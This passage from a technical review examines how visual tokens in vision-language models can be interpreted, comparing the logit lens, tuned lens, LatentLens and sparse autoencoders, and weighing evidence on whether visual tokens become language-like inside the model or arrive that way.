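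The logit lens misses some content, which explains at least some of the gap. In a randomly chosen example from layer 16 of OLMo with CLIP, the logit lens returned "minority", "mostly" and a word fragment. For the same hidden state, the input-embedding lens returned "him", "men" and "Boys", and the top match from LatentLens was a phrase about a balding man. The last two methods independently returned results referring to a man, but none of the logit lens's top three did.

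But LatentLens had two advantages that have little to do with what the tokens contain. The judge saw whole words from LatentLens, but often only word fragments from the other methods. LatentLens also draws all its candidates from descriptions of photographs, while the logit lens chooses from the whole vocabulary, which includes pieces of program code. In the random examples, the logit lens returned "UnitOfWork" and "classpath". Even an arbitrary word from image captions, such as "white" or "background", is far more likely to suit a patch than "classpath" is. Restricting the logit lens to words that occur in Visual Genome would easily show how much of the 44-point gap is due to this difference in candidates.

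### Turning the vectors back

If layers merely turn the content, the obvious remedy is to turn it back before reading it. This is the idea of the tuned lens, which a 2023 study of text models proposed after the logit lens failed on some of them. For each layer, it learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ and applies the unembedding matrix to

$$\hat{h} = h + Wh + b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting word probabilities and those at the last layer. In the invented example, the tuned lens could learn to rotate the early vector from 80 degrees to 20.

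Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images. They chose the three models with the lowest logit lens scores and the one with the highest. These are the percentages of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
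| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens raised the score by 1.8 points on one model and lowered it on the other three, probably because it learns to imitate the last layer's output. At the last position of a prompt, that output is the model's real prediction of the next word, but at a visual position it was never trained to serve any purpose. If the last layer gives "the" for a visual token on the dog's head, a perfectly trained tuned lens will give "the" for that token at every layer.

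OLMo with CLIP fits this explanation only in part. The tuned lens improved the readings in its early layers, as expected for a model whose deep layers are readable. But the score fell by 31–44 points in layers 24–31, where little should have been left to correct. Perhaps the readings get worse in the last layer and the tuned lens learned to copy them, or perhaps the training went wrong. The tuned lens's failure doesn't show that the content was missing, since LatentLens found plenty of it in the same models.

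### Next words, fragments and commas

A language model's unembedding matrix is trained to predict the next word, so the logit lens may return a word that would follow a visual token's content instead of one that describes it. This is easiest to notice when the image contains writing. In OLMo with CLIP, where the lens otherwise does comparatively well, it returned "potato" for the written word "couch".

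The same error is harder to notice in an ordinary photograph, because the reading looks sensible whatever its source. If the logit lens returns "dog" for a patch on the leash, the vision encoder may have mixed information about the dog into that patch, or the language model may be predicting a word that often appears near "leash". Krojer and colleagues give examples of next-word readings but don't estimate how common they are.

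If a tokenizer splits "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", the logit lens can't show the whole word, however well the visual token represents the object, because no single vocabulary item names it. LatentLens can recover the word because it has the sentence that each match came from, while a reader of the logit lens has to guess.

Then there are the commas and articles. *When Language Overwrites Vision*, from May 2026, attributes these to a part of the hidden state that visual tokens share with text in general. To find it, the researchers turned captions into vectors and computed their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for several different sets of text. They then subtracted the first $k$ of them from the visual tokens:

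$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m) \cdot u_i\big)\, u_i$$

Here $v$ is the visual token's vector, $m$ is the average text vector and $u_i$ is the $i$-th principal component.

The two-dimensional example shows why this can change the top word. A hidden state of (2, 3) has a "dog" component of 2 and a larger "the" component of 3, so the logit lens returns "the". Subtracting everything in the "the" direction (with $m$ at zero) leaves (2, 0), so the top word becomes "dog" even though the "dog" component hasn't changed.

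The words that appeared after the subtraction, such as "refrigerator", are striking, but they come from only eleven patches in four images, with no count of how often the new word was right. Removing the strongest component guarantees that something else ranks first. A fair test would also subtract random directions of the same size and check patches where the right answer is known.

The paper's probes are better evidence that the content was present. The researchers trained linear classifiers at every layer to recognize 80 kinds of object from the visual tokens, and recognition improved throughout the network after the subtraction. If they subtracted the components from the same hidden states they probed, the subtraction can't have added information, because any direction a linear classifier can use afterwards was also available before. It would only have made the content easier to find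 for a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. If they subtracted the components earlier in the network, the later layers may have computed something different, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the original model.

The subtraction also changed the models' captions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 35.2% to 29.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 67%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so part of that improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects. These results suggest that the component isn't essential to describing images, but they don't confirm that "refrigerator" was the right reading for its patch.

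The commas may have an explanation similar to that of "potato", rather than being a sign of language overwriting vision. The last few layers predict the next word, and commas, articles and prepositions are among the most common next words in any text. Because the same layers also process the visual tokens, they may push those tokens towards common words when there is nothing better to predict.

### Content that leaves its patch

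The logit lens could also misdescribe a visual token because information about its image patch has moved out of that token. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, argues that visual tokens lose their connection to their patches as the language model mixes them with text. It reports that maps made with the lens often work badly on Qwen2.5-VL, showing scattered bright patches instead of a clear outline of the object.

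The cause may be that visual tokens pick up content from earlier patches, or that later layers obscure the original content with what they add. Visual tokens can't mix with the question, because the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. They also lose nothing when a text position copies from them, because attention changes only the receiving position.

The paper's supplement gives a better explanation. The training loss covers only the text, so the last layer's visual states receive no gradient. States one layer earlier do receive a gradient, but the text's attention to each visual token limits its strength, and that attention is usually weak. Training therefore does almost nothing to keep the model's final visual states readable.

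The proposed remedy is to add such a reason. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all visual positions, $\mathcal{O}$ those inside a box around the object, and $p(v \mid h_s)$ the probability that the lens gives the object's name $v$ at position $s$ in the last layer. The additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{O}} \log p(v \mid h_s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I} \setminus \mathcal{O}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{I} \setminus \mathcal{O}} \log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

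The first sum rewards "dog" on the dog, and the second penalizes "dog" on the lawn. The researchers added half of this loss to the usual one and fine-tuned two models on images with boxes around objects. They then turned the lens maps into outlines and measured their overlap with the true outlines on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg, which ask for the object that a phrase describes:

| Model | Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, ordinary loss only | Fine-tuned, both losses |
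|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RefCOCO | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RefCOCOg | 49.5 | 51.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RefCOCO | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RefCOCOg | 53.2 | 54.5 | 65.9 |

The original Qwen2.5-VL did better than the original LLaVA-1.5, which seems to conflict with the claim that the lens works worse on Qwen2.5-VL. The way the researchers drew the outlines could explain this. They kept every patch that scored above the average for its image, so a dog patch could count even if "dog" had a probability of one in a thousand, as long as most other patches had less. If the right patches still score above average, the content can't have spread very far, but it may be too faint to show up as a top word or a bright spot.

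The new loss rewards exactly what the lens measures, so after training with it, a good map is no longer independent evidence about what the model represents. Other tests are needed. On POPE, a different task, Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned on RefCOCO data scored 87.9% with both losses and 86.3% with only the ordinary one, compared with 86.8% for the original model. This small gain must come from changes that the new loss caused in earlier layers, because the last layer's visual states can't affect any answer.

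### How scoring changes the numbers

Published scores for the lens range from a few percent to over 90%, and much of this variation comes from how studies define a correct description. Neo and colleagues counted a patch as correct only if the class name ranked first, so even at each image's best layer, only about a quarter of the object's patches qualified. The GPT-5 judge accepts "fur" for a patch of a dog and considers five words instead of one, so the scores of 60–80% for OLMo's deep layers may reflect the lenient criteria as much as the model.

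*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* is more lenient in another respect. It counts an object as found if its name is among the top five words at any visual token in the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B that gives the lens 576 attempts. Suppose that an unrelated token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of listing "dog" among its five words. If the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one hit somewhere in the image would be

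$$1 - 0.999^{576} \approx 0.44$$

A method could then find 44% of dogs without reading anything from the image. The real rate may be far lower, but only a baseline, such as the score for objects that aren't in the picture, can establish that. Taking the maximum over all layers similarly adds more chances for an accidental match. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* describes this as an earlier group's practice.

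The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores themselves, as long as both methods are scored by the same rule. The input-embedding lens found more objects than the logit lens by this rule in the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Krojer and colleagues found the same order with a very different rule, which makes the case against the logit lens in shallow layers fairly strong.

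Krojer and colleagues' 24% for the logit lens is an average over nine layers, and in a 32-layer model five of these were layer 8 or earlier. The average therefore gives extra weight to the layers where the lens works worst. The lens would do much better if used only in deep layers of a suitable model. Each point on their curves is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 patches, so a score of 70% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 60% to 78%.

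LatentLens also needs a chance baseline, and two of the control runs come close to providing one. After only 100 steps of training, when the connector had learned almost nothing, the judge still found 11.7% of tokens interpretable. In the other run, the model learned to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The judge still found about 38% of its tokens interpretable, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The same pair of networks trained on captions scored 72%, well above both figures. But a score in the thirties, for any of the three methods, could come largely from words that suit almost any photograph.

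A method for reading visual tokens shouldn't find a fitting word for 100% of them. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, about 40% of the tokens that the connector delivers carry no content specific to the image. Some of them are almost identical in every picture, and their closest input embeddings are those of meaningless fragments such as "igh" and "jav". Removing the two groups that behave as attention sinks left LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score almost unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7. An unreadable result is correct for such tokens, and any fitting word found for one would be luck.

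The ranks that Veikherman and colleagues used avoid part of the problem with top words, since a comma in first place doesn't change the order of the possible answers. But their approach needs a list of those answers in advance. It can show that "yellow" ranks above "blue" for a car patch only if a researcher has already decided to look for a colour.

### The case for using it anyway

The logit lens needs no training data, no collection of sentences and no second model, and a researcher can use it to inspect any layer of an open model within minutes. LatentLens took about 13 hours to set up for each language model and 26 gigabytes to store, although a 250-megabyte index with 1% of the vectors worked nearly as well.

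Needing no training is also a scientific advantage of the logit lens. A probe may learn to recognize a dog from the lawn around it, and LatentLens can only find what its sentences mention. The logit lens uses a matrix that the model already has, and its readings are the words this matrix would produce if the model stopped at the layer being read. That makes it the right measure of how close a hidden state is to becoming an output word, and the better scores of other methods are not relevant to that question. The argument is weaker for visual positions than for text positions, because the model never produces a word at visual positions.

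The two errors also don't weaken a claim equally. LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has about 32,000 items, so "dog" would rarely rank first on a dog patch by chance. A specific, fitting word in first place is therefore good evidence that the token carries some information about the dog, particularly if background patches don't show the word. A missing word is weak evidence of anything, especially in shallow layers. Most of the doubtful conclusions drawn from the lens rely on missing words, including the idea that visual tokens have no word-like content until the middle of the network.

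### Where LatentLens is weak

LatentLens can only return words that occur in its collection. Visual Genome describes everyday photographs, so a medical scan or a circuit diagram would get the nearest everyday phrase, however poor the match. Nouns made up 45–50% of the matches, which Krojer and colleagues acknowledge may be because the collection names a lot of objects. Retraining the same model with a different random seed also changed half of the five best matches, although the new ones had similar meanings.

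The judge's standard is generous. Its instructions allow abstract matches to include "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". About a third of the fitting words were abstract or global, and the most common abstract ones were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop". A token therefore counts as interpretable if at least one of its five words is suitable, even if none of them identifies what the patch depicts.

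LatentLens also did much worse on some existing models. It averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 78% on Molmo-72B, and 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Those last scores were still better than the other two methods', but generic words alone can reach that range. Model size can't fully explain the low scores, since Molmo-72B is larger and did much better, and Krojer and colleagues leave the cause open. Their statement that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model they studied doesn't hold for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

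They also didn't test whether the words they found affect what a model does. Their results give some reason to doubt that they do. The models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, had about as many interpretable tokens as the others, but their captions scored only 4.3–4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6–7.1 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP.

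## Whether visual tokens become language-like inside the model or arrive that way

The logit lens yields few fitting words at visual positions in shallow layers and more in later ones, while LatentLens yields them at almost every depth. These results suggest different accounts of what happens to a visual token on the dog's head. In one, the connector outputs a vector unlike the language model's own representations, and the layers gradually turn it into something like the word "dog". In the other, the vector is already language-like when it enters the model. Researchers who favour the second account mostly mean that the vector resembles the hidden state of "dog" in the middle layers, after the model has processed the word as part of a sentence, rather than the word's input embedding.

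Whether visual tokens become language-like inside the model or arrive that way depends partly on what counts as language-like. A visual token might be close to a word's input embedding, be close to a word's hidden state at the same or a different layer, or consist of the same components as text. None of these similarities guarantees that the model processes the token as it would the word.

### Text features in visual tokens

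The main evidence for gradual translation comes from Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small 26-layer language model, and trained only a linear connector. Because the language model stayed frozen, it kept the representations it had learned from text, and the connector had to adapt the image to them. The combined model works, though not very well. It answers 39.6% of GQA questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

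To look for text components in the visual tokens, they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large fixed set:

$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Training favours accurate reconstructions from few active features. Many features respond to a recognizable topic, such as dogs, so a language model can write a short description of each such feature from the texts that activate it.

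Venhoff and colleagues took ready-made SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2, all trained on text, and applied them to the 256 visual tokens of each image. They measured the reconstruction error and the share of features that were active:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i^l - \hat{h}_i^l \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{SAE}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert z_i^l \right\rVert_0$$

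Here $N$ is the number of visual tokens, $d_{\text{SAE}}$ is the number of features, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. If 160 of 16,000 features are active on average, $S_l$ is 0.01. The paper calls this measure sparsity, although a lower value means a sparser representation.

A low error with few active features doesn't show that the features relate to the image. To test this, the researchers removed features that respond to a large share of images or texts, then took the three strongest remaining features across all of an image's visual tokens. GPT-4o judged whether the description of at least one of them strongly matched something in the image. For comparison, the researchers also ran text-only prompts that stated the relevant information.

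All three measures settled around layer 18. Before that, the visual tokens had higher errors and more active features, and the strongest features matched the image less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with language in the early layers and become fully mapped onto language features in the middle to late ones.

The reconstruction error doesn't correct for vector length, and the vectors for visual tokens are often much longer than those for text tokens. If a visual token's vector is ten times as long as a text token's and the SAE reconstructs both equally well in relative terms, the visual token's error is still 100 times as large. A longer vector can also push more features above zero. Length is less likely to explain the feature match, which depends on which features are strongest.

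### Visual and text tokens that merge near the end

A frozen language model cannot adapt to images. In *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, Suharitdamrong and colleagues (2026) trained the language model together with the vision encoder and the connector. They compared three ways of injecting visual tokens, using the same training data for each. The first model places the tokens in the text sequence, as LLaVA does. The second uses gated cross-attention, as Flamingo does, and the third adds the tokens to the keys and values of the language model's existing attention. Visual tokens pass through the layers only in the LLaVA-style model. In the other two, each layer receives a new version of them from the vision encoder through its own connector.

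The researchers projected the hidden states of image and text onto three principal components. In the middle layers of the LLaVA-style model, image and text occupied separate narrow cones, which merged by the final layers. In the other two models, image and text stayed apart at every layer.

Three dimensions can't establish that the hidden states coincide, because two groups may overlap there and differ in the hundreds of dimensions left out. Even if visual and text tokens do converge in the last layers, a visual token from a dog may not come to resemble the word "dog". Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BASIC*, applied the input-embedding lens at different layers and found that in deep layers, the vocabulary item closest to a visual token tended to be the one that marks the end of a text. A visual token that moves towards this item becomes more like text but less like any word that describes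 the image.

Better evidence that the layers process the visual tokens comes from Suharitdamrong and colleagues, who compared layers using centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. In the LLaVA-style model, the visual tokens changed smoothly and mostly in later layers, whereas text tokens changed mostly in early ones. Rotating all the visual tokens in the same way can make the logit lens misleading but wouldn't affect this measure, so the layers must have changed how the tokens relate to one another. However, most of these analyses used a language model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

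A language model can use visual vectors that never come to resemble text, as the models without convergence show. The one that injects images through its existing attention performed nearly as well as the LLaVA-style model on most benchmarks, but did worse on video and on reading text in images. The researchers suspect that convergence helps with reading. The model probably also reads worse because its visual tokens can't attend to each other, which makes it hard to combine letters spread over several patches.

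### A match with the middle layers from the start

LatentLens searches hidden states of text from several layers, so it can also show which layer of text a visual token most resembles. Krojer and colleagues recorded the layers of the five closest matches for visual tokens at each depth, and found that visual tokens at the input mostly matched text from the middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. If visual tokens were gradually translated into language, one might expect early ones to match either text from early layers or nothing in particular.

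In OLMo-7B with the SigLIP encoder, visual tokens at the input mostly matched text from layer 8. From layer 8 onward, they matched text from their own layer. In Qwen2-7B with the same encoder, visual tokens at every layer matched text from layer 16. Visual tokens in the Llama 3 models also tended to match text from a single layer throughout. In six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual tokens at the input also matched text from later layers, so the effect isn't limited to frozen language models.

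The layer numbers are approximate because the index contains text only from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and two layers near the end. A visual token that best resembled layer 11 would have to match layer 8 or 16. The index also leaves out the input embeddings, though visual tokens at the input rarely matched layers 1 and 2, which it does include.

A more serious possibility is that text states from the middle layers are close to almost any vector. This could happen if a few dimensions with extreme values dominated the cosine, but Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign of that. Shuffling the entries within each visual token and repeating the search would be a useful further check. If the shuffled tokens also matched text states from layer 16, we could learn little about images from the leap.

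Even if the match is real, the translation may be incomplete at the input. The closest match may be quite distant, and Krojer and colleagues note that the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their matches typically increases in deeper layers. A token whose closest match at the input is "dog" can therefore move closer to "dog" in later layers.

### Why long vectors change little

Krojer and colleagues also found that visual tokens change very little from layer to layer. Their length offers a simple explanation. Each layer normalizes a hidden state before processing it, so the size of what the layer adds doesn't depend directly on how long the hidden state is. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to what is already there. A text token of length 5 and a visual token of length 50 then turn by very different angles:

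$$\arctan\frac{5}{5} = 45^\circ, \qquad \arctan\frac{5}{50} \approx 5.7^\circ$$

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) tested this by multiplying the connector's output by 0.01. With their norms reduced, the visual tokens changed across layers much as text tokens do, and the model's understanding of images got worse. The paper concludes that the connector gives visual tokens large norms so that they bypass the shallow layers and arrive ready for the middle ones.

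The damage supports the idea that visual tokens need protection from the shallow layers, but the intervention was drastic. If visual tokens are 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens, multiplying them by 0.01 makes many of them far shorter than text tokens, at lengths that never occurred in training. Reducing them to the typical length of a text token would be a fairer test. The result also doesn't show why training made them long.

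### Skipping the shallow layers

If the shallow layers translate visual tokens, skipping them should hurt performance. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, tested this on existing models without retraining. They copied the visual tokens unchanged from one layer to a later one and prevented text from attending to them in the layers between. On a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is performance without an image, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B all stayed above 0.9 when the first six layers were skipped.

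With text-only inputs, by contrast, skipping just a few early layers reduced performance on language tasks almost to chance. This is likely because early layers combine word pieces into words and phrases, a step that image patches don't need.

These results support early arrival more strongly than the cosine similarities do, because they show that middle layers can use the connector's output almost unchanged. They also show that the models don't depend on the first six layers to translate images, though layers 7–18 might still do so.

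In OneVision, visual tokens evidently undergo some translation or other processing before the text uses them. In layers 6–12, blocking attention from text to image did no harm, but skipping the layers for visual tokens did a lot of harm. In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, the two interventions took effect at about the same depth. The processing in OneVision needn't make the tokens more language-like. It might combine information from different patches, for example.

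The late-entry experiments in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* used retrained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. In two other versions, the visual tokens enter at the input, but either attention or the feed-forward networks can no longer change them. Text can still attend to them in both:

| Version | General questions | Text in images | Locating objects | Avoiding false objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
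| Original model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
| Entry at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
| No attention updates to visual tokens | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
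| No feed-forward updates to visual tokens | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |

Inserting visual tokens as late as layer 10 lowers scores by less than two points on average. But the researchers trained these models for late entry, so the connector could learn to produce whatever the entry layer required. The scores therefore show that a connector can supply the middle layers directly, but they don't establish whether ordinary connectors do. Palacios and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this question because it used ordinary connectors.

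The last two rows suggest that general questions require little processing at the visual positions. But the score for locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 without attention updates, probably because identifying "the dog on the left" requires comparing patches. Neither version switches off both kinds of update, so either kind might partly compensate for the loss of the other.

The same paper infers from a small test that visual tokens are largely "pre-linguistic", meaning they need little translation. The researchers drew single objects small enough to fit into one patch. For five of the six objects the model recognized, it also answered questions about colour and number correctly. This shows that one visual token can carry several facts. But the answers came from the whole network, so the test doesn't show how language-like the token was when it arrived.

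### Images and captions that lead to the same state

Palacios and colleagues also argue that training on images and instructions aligns visual content with the model's existing text representations in the middle layers. They compared prompts containing an image with prompts in which a caption replaced it. For each pair, they took the hidden state at the last position and checked whether prompts that were neighbours in one set were also neighbours in the other. Their measure is called information imbalance:

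$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Each of the $N$ image prompts has a nearest neighbour, the other image prompt with the most similar hidden state. The rank $r_i$ is that neighbour's position when the caption prompts are sorted by similarity instead. With 1,000 prompts, unrelated sets would give an average rank of about 500 and a $\Delta$ of about 1. If the nearest neighbours were always the same in both sets, every rank would be 1 and $\Delta$ would be 0.002.

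After training, the imbalance was lowest in the middle of the network, at about layers 6–13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8–13 in InternVL2-8B and 16–22 in OneVision-4B. Probes gave a similar result. They used questions with ten possible classes, varied which letter stood for which class, and measured the share of a hidden state's neighbours that belonged to the same class. This share peaked at 0.9 around layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5 and later dropped below 0.4, as the hidden states regrouped by answer letter.

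These measurements show that an image of a dog and a sentence about a dog lead to similar states in the middle layers. But they all come from the last position, which collects content from other positions. The visual tokens could remain quite unlike text, as long as attention extracts the right content from them. The measurements are therefore compatible with both accounts.

The same limitation applies to the training experiment. Palacios and colleagues trained the connector together with selected layers of the language model and compared the results with full training. In LLaVA-1.5, training only layers 6–16 reached 98.9% of the performance of full training, while training the other 21 layers reached 93.7%. In OneVision, training layers 8–25 reached 100.4%, and training an equal number of other layers reached 98.0%. The advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks that depend heavily on the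 image.

Middle layers are evidently a good place to adapt a model to images, but this doesn't show whether they learn to translate the visual tokens or to use tokens that are already suitable. If the connector produced tokens that perfectly matched the model's middle-layer text states, the middle layers would have little to learn. The usefulness of training them is therefore, if anything, weak evidence against the tokens arriving fully language-like. The difference between the two choices of layers is also modest.

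### Resemblance to input embeddings

Some researchers have looked for visual tokens that already resemble the input embeddings of words when they enter the language model. *LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared a connector's output with the vocabulary at several stages of training. For a picture of apples, the closest items changed from "numerous" and "Arts" to "five" and "Green Apple". This suggests that training can produce the resemblance even when no loss directly targets it, but the evidence is two illustrated examples, with no averages.

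They then built a connector, also called LangBridge, that produces each visual token $v$ as a mixture of word embeddings $t_k$:

$$v = \sum_{k=1}^{19{,}200} p_k\, t_k$$

With Llama 3 8B, it scored 64.0 on GQA and 78.0 on ScienceQA, compared with 63.2 and 78.6 for an ordinary connector. So forcing visual tokens to be mixtures of words apparently hardly reduces performance.

How much this proves depends on the weights. If they are probabilities, as the paper describes them, no visual token can be longer than the longest word embedding, and the result would suggest that visual tokens don't need their unusual length. But the paper's formula for the weights has no softmax. Without one, the weights can take any value, and 19,200 word embeddings in 4,096 dimensions can almost certainly combine into any vector, so the connector would differ little from an ordinary one.

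A connector trained with the small model Qwen2-0.5B also worked with Llama 3 8B, scoring 64.1 on GQA, after the researchers replaced one model's word embeddings with the other's. This is more impressive because the same mixture of words had to be useful in both models. But the researchers trained the combined model on instructions afterwards, which gave it a chance to adapt.

Tang and colleagues replaced each visual token in an existing model with its closest vocabulary item. For a photograph of a clock tower, these items included "Tower", "clock", "Hall", "stone" and "tree". The model still described a large building with a prominent clock tower, but it no longer mentioned the trees or the two people from its original description.

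This example shows that the nearest words contain enough information for a rough description. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on words, and neither do the object names inserted into videos. A better test would subtract the nearest word's direction from each visual token, keeping only what the replacement discards. If the model could still produce the description, it wouldn't need the tokens' resemblance to words.

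Tang and colleagues also observe that many visual tokens start out closest to meaningless items and move towards fitting words in the shallow layers, which supports gradual translation. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* argues for early arrival, but it also finds that visual tokens become more word-like inside the model. Only about 2% of the tokens on an object have the object's name among their five closest items at the input, compared with about 10% after layer 7.

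To exploit this refinement, Tang and colleagues trained the connector to imitate what the language model later makes of its output. The target is a weighted average of the same visual token's states in layers 1–16 of 32:

$$\hat{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i\, h^i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} j^2}$$

Later layers have more weight in the target, so its average depth is about layer 12. The researchers report improvements on a wide range of benchmarks. These improvements would be surprising if the connector already delivered everything the middle layers contain, though an extra training signal can help for other reasons.

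### One vector, different SAEs

The SAE results and the Mid-Layer Leap conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the connector delivers exactly the vector that "dog" has at layer 16. LatentLens would match it with layer 16 from the start. But the SAE for layer 2 learned to reconstruct text states from layer 2, so it might represent this vector badly and activate many unsuitable features. Venhoff and colleagues' measures could then improve as the visual token approached layer 16, even if the token never changed, because each successive SAE was trained on text states from closer to that layer.

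The two patterns that Krojer and colleagues found would lead to different SAE reconstruction errors after layer 16. If the visual tokens kept resembling layer 16 representations, as in Qwen2, the SAEs of later layers should again reconstruct them badly. If they changed in step with text, as in OLMo, the error should stay low. The Gemma results fit the OLMo pattern better, because visual and text tokens become similar late in the network and show no sign of separating again. Gemma's layers must then change the visual tokens, if only by updating them along with text.

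The depths don't match perfectly, since layer 8 or 16 of a 32-layer model is a quarter or half of the way through, whereas layer 18 of 26 is more than two thirds. The models differ, so this isn't a contradiction, but some real translation could still happen in Gemma's middle layers. Applying the SAE from layer 18 to the visual tokens at the input would test this directly. A low error would support the view that the tokens arrive language-like, and a high one would mean that they still have to change, at least if the researchers first rescaled them to the typical length of text states at layer 18.

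### Late alignment in Gemma, none in Llama

Early arrival at a middle layer doesn't explain the results for Llama. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Venhoff and colleagues' measurements on three frozen language models. Visual tokens again aligned with text features only in later layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but they never did in Llama 3.1 8B. There, the reconstruction error and the share of active features stayed high throughout the network, and the strongest features rarely matched the image at any layer.

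LatentLens, however, found fitting words for most visual tokens in two versions of the closely related Llama 3 8B. If those tokens resemble text from one particular layer, the SAE for that layer should reconstruct them fairly well, with less error than the SAEs for other layers. The error doesn't dip at any layer, so the explanation that works for Gemma is at best incomplete.

The results may differ because the two methods measure different things. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, whereas the SAE error increases with it. The closest match can also leave most of a vector unexplained. If the cosine between a visual token and "dog" is 0.4, the direction of "dog" accounts for only $0.4^2$, or 16%, of the token's squared length. LatentLens would return "dog" if nothing else was closer, while the SAE would have to reconstruct the other 84% as well. Visual tokens in Llama may therefore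 contain a recognizable text component along with much that has no counterpart in text.

Kravets and colleagues found that visual tokens can align with text from the first layer if trained to. Their method, VISTA, adds the SAE reconstruction error at selected layers to the usual loss and changes only the connector. This produced immediate alignment in both Gemma and Llama. In the smaller Gemma model with DINOv2 as the encoder, the strongest features matched the image about three times as often. Performance fell slightly in the smaller Gemma model and improved on most benchmarks in Llama. Delayed alignment is therefore avoidable, though it persists under ordinary training.

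A feature can count as a match even when it is active on the wrong patch, because the judge considers the image as a whole. In VISTA models based on the smaller Gemma, the token that activated an object's feature most strongly lay inside the object's box 93% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP with the same language model, so their matches may often reflect what is in the picture without showing that the right visual token represents it.

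To test whether the text features have any effect, Kravets and colleagues edited the visual tokens on an object. They subtracted the direction of a feature such as "cat", or added that of "dog", and asked the model to describe the picture. An LLM judged the descriptions of 100 images. With DINOv2 and VISTA, removal succeeded without invented details for 47 images and replacement for 59. With an ordinary connector, removal succeeded for only 10 and replacement for 3.

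An ordinary visual token therefore doesn't respond to these edits as we would expect a text-like state to. Its length could again be part of the reason, since adding a "dog" vector of a given size barely changes the direction of a very long token. Unless the edits account for length, we can't tell from their failure whether the token lacks usable text features or the edit was too weak to change it.

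## Whether readable content is used by the model

A correct reading of a visual token doesn't show that the model uses what the token contains. The number words on background patches, for example, had no detectable effect on the description.

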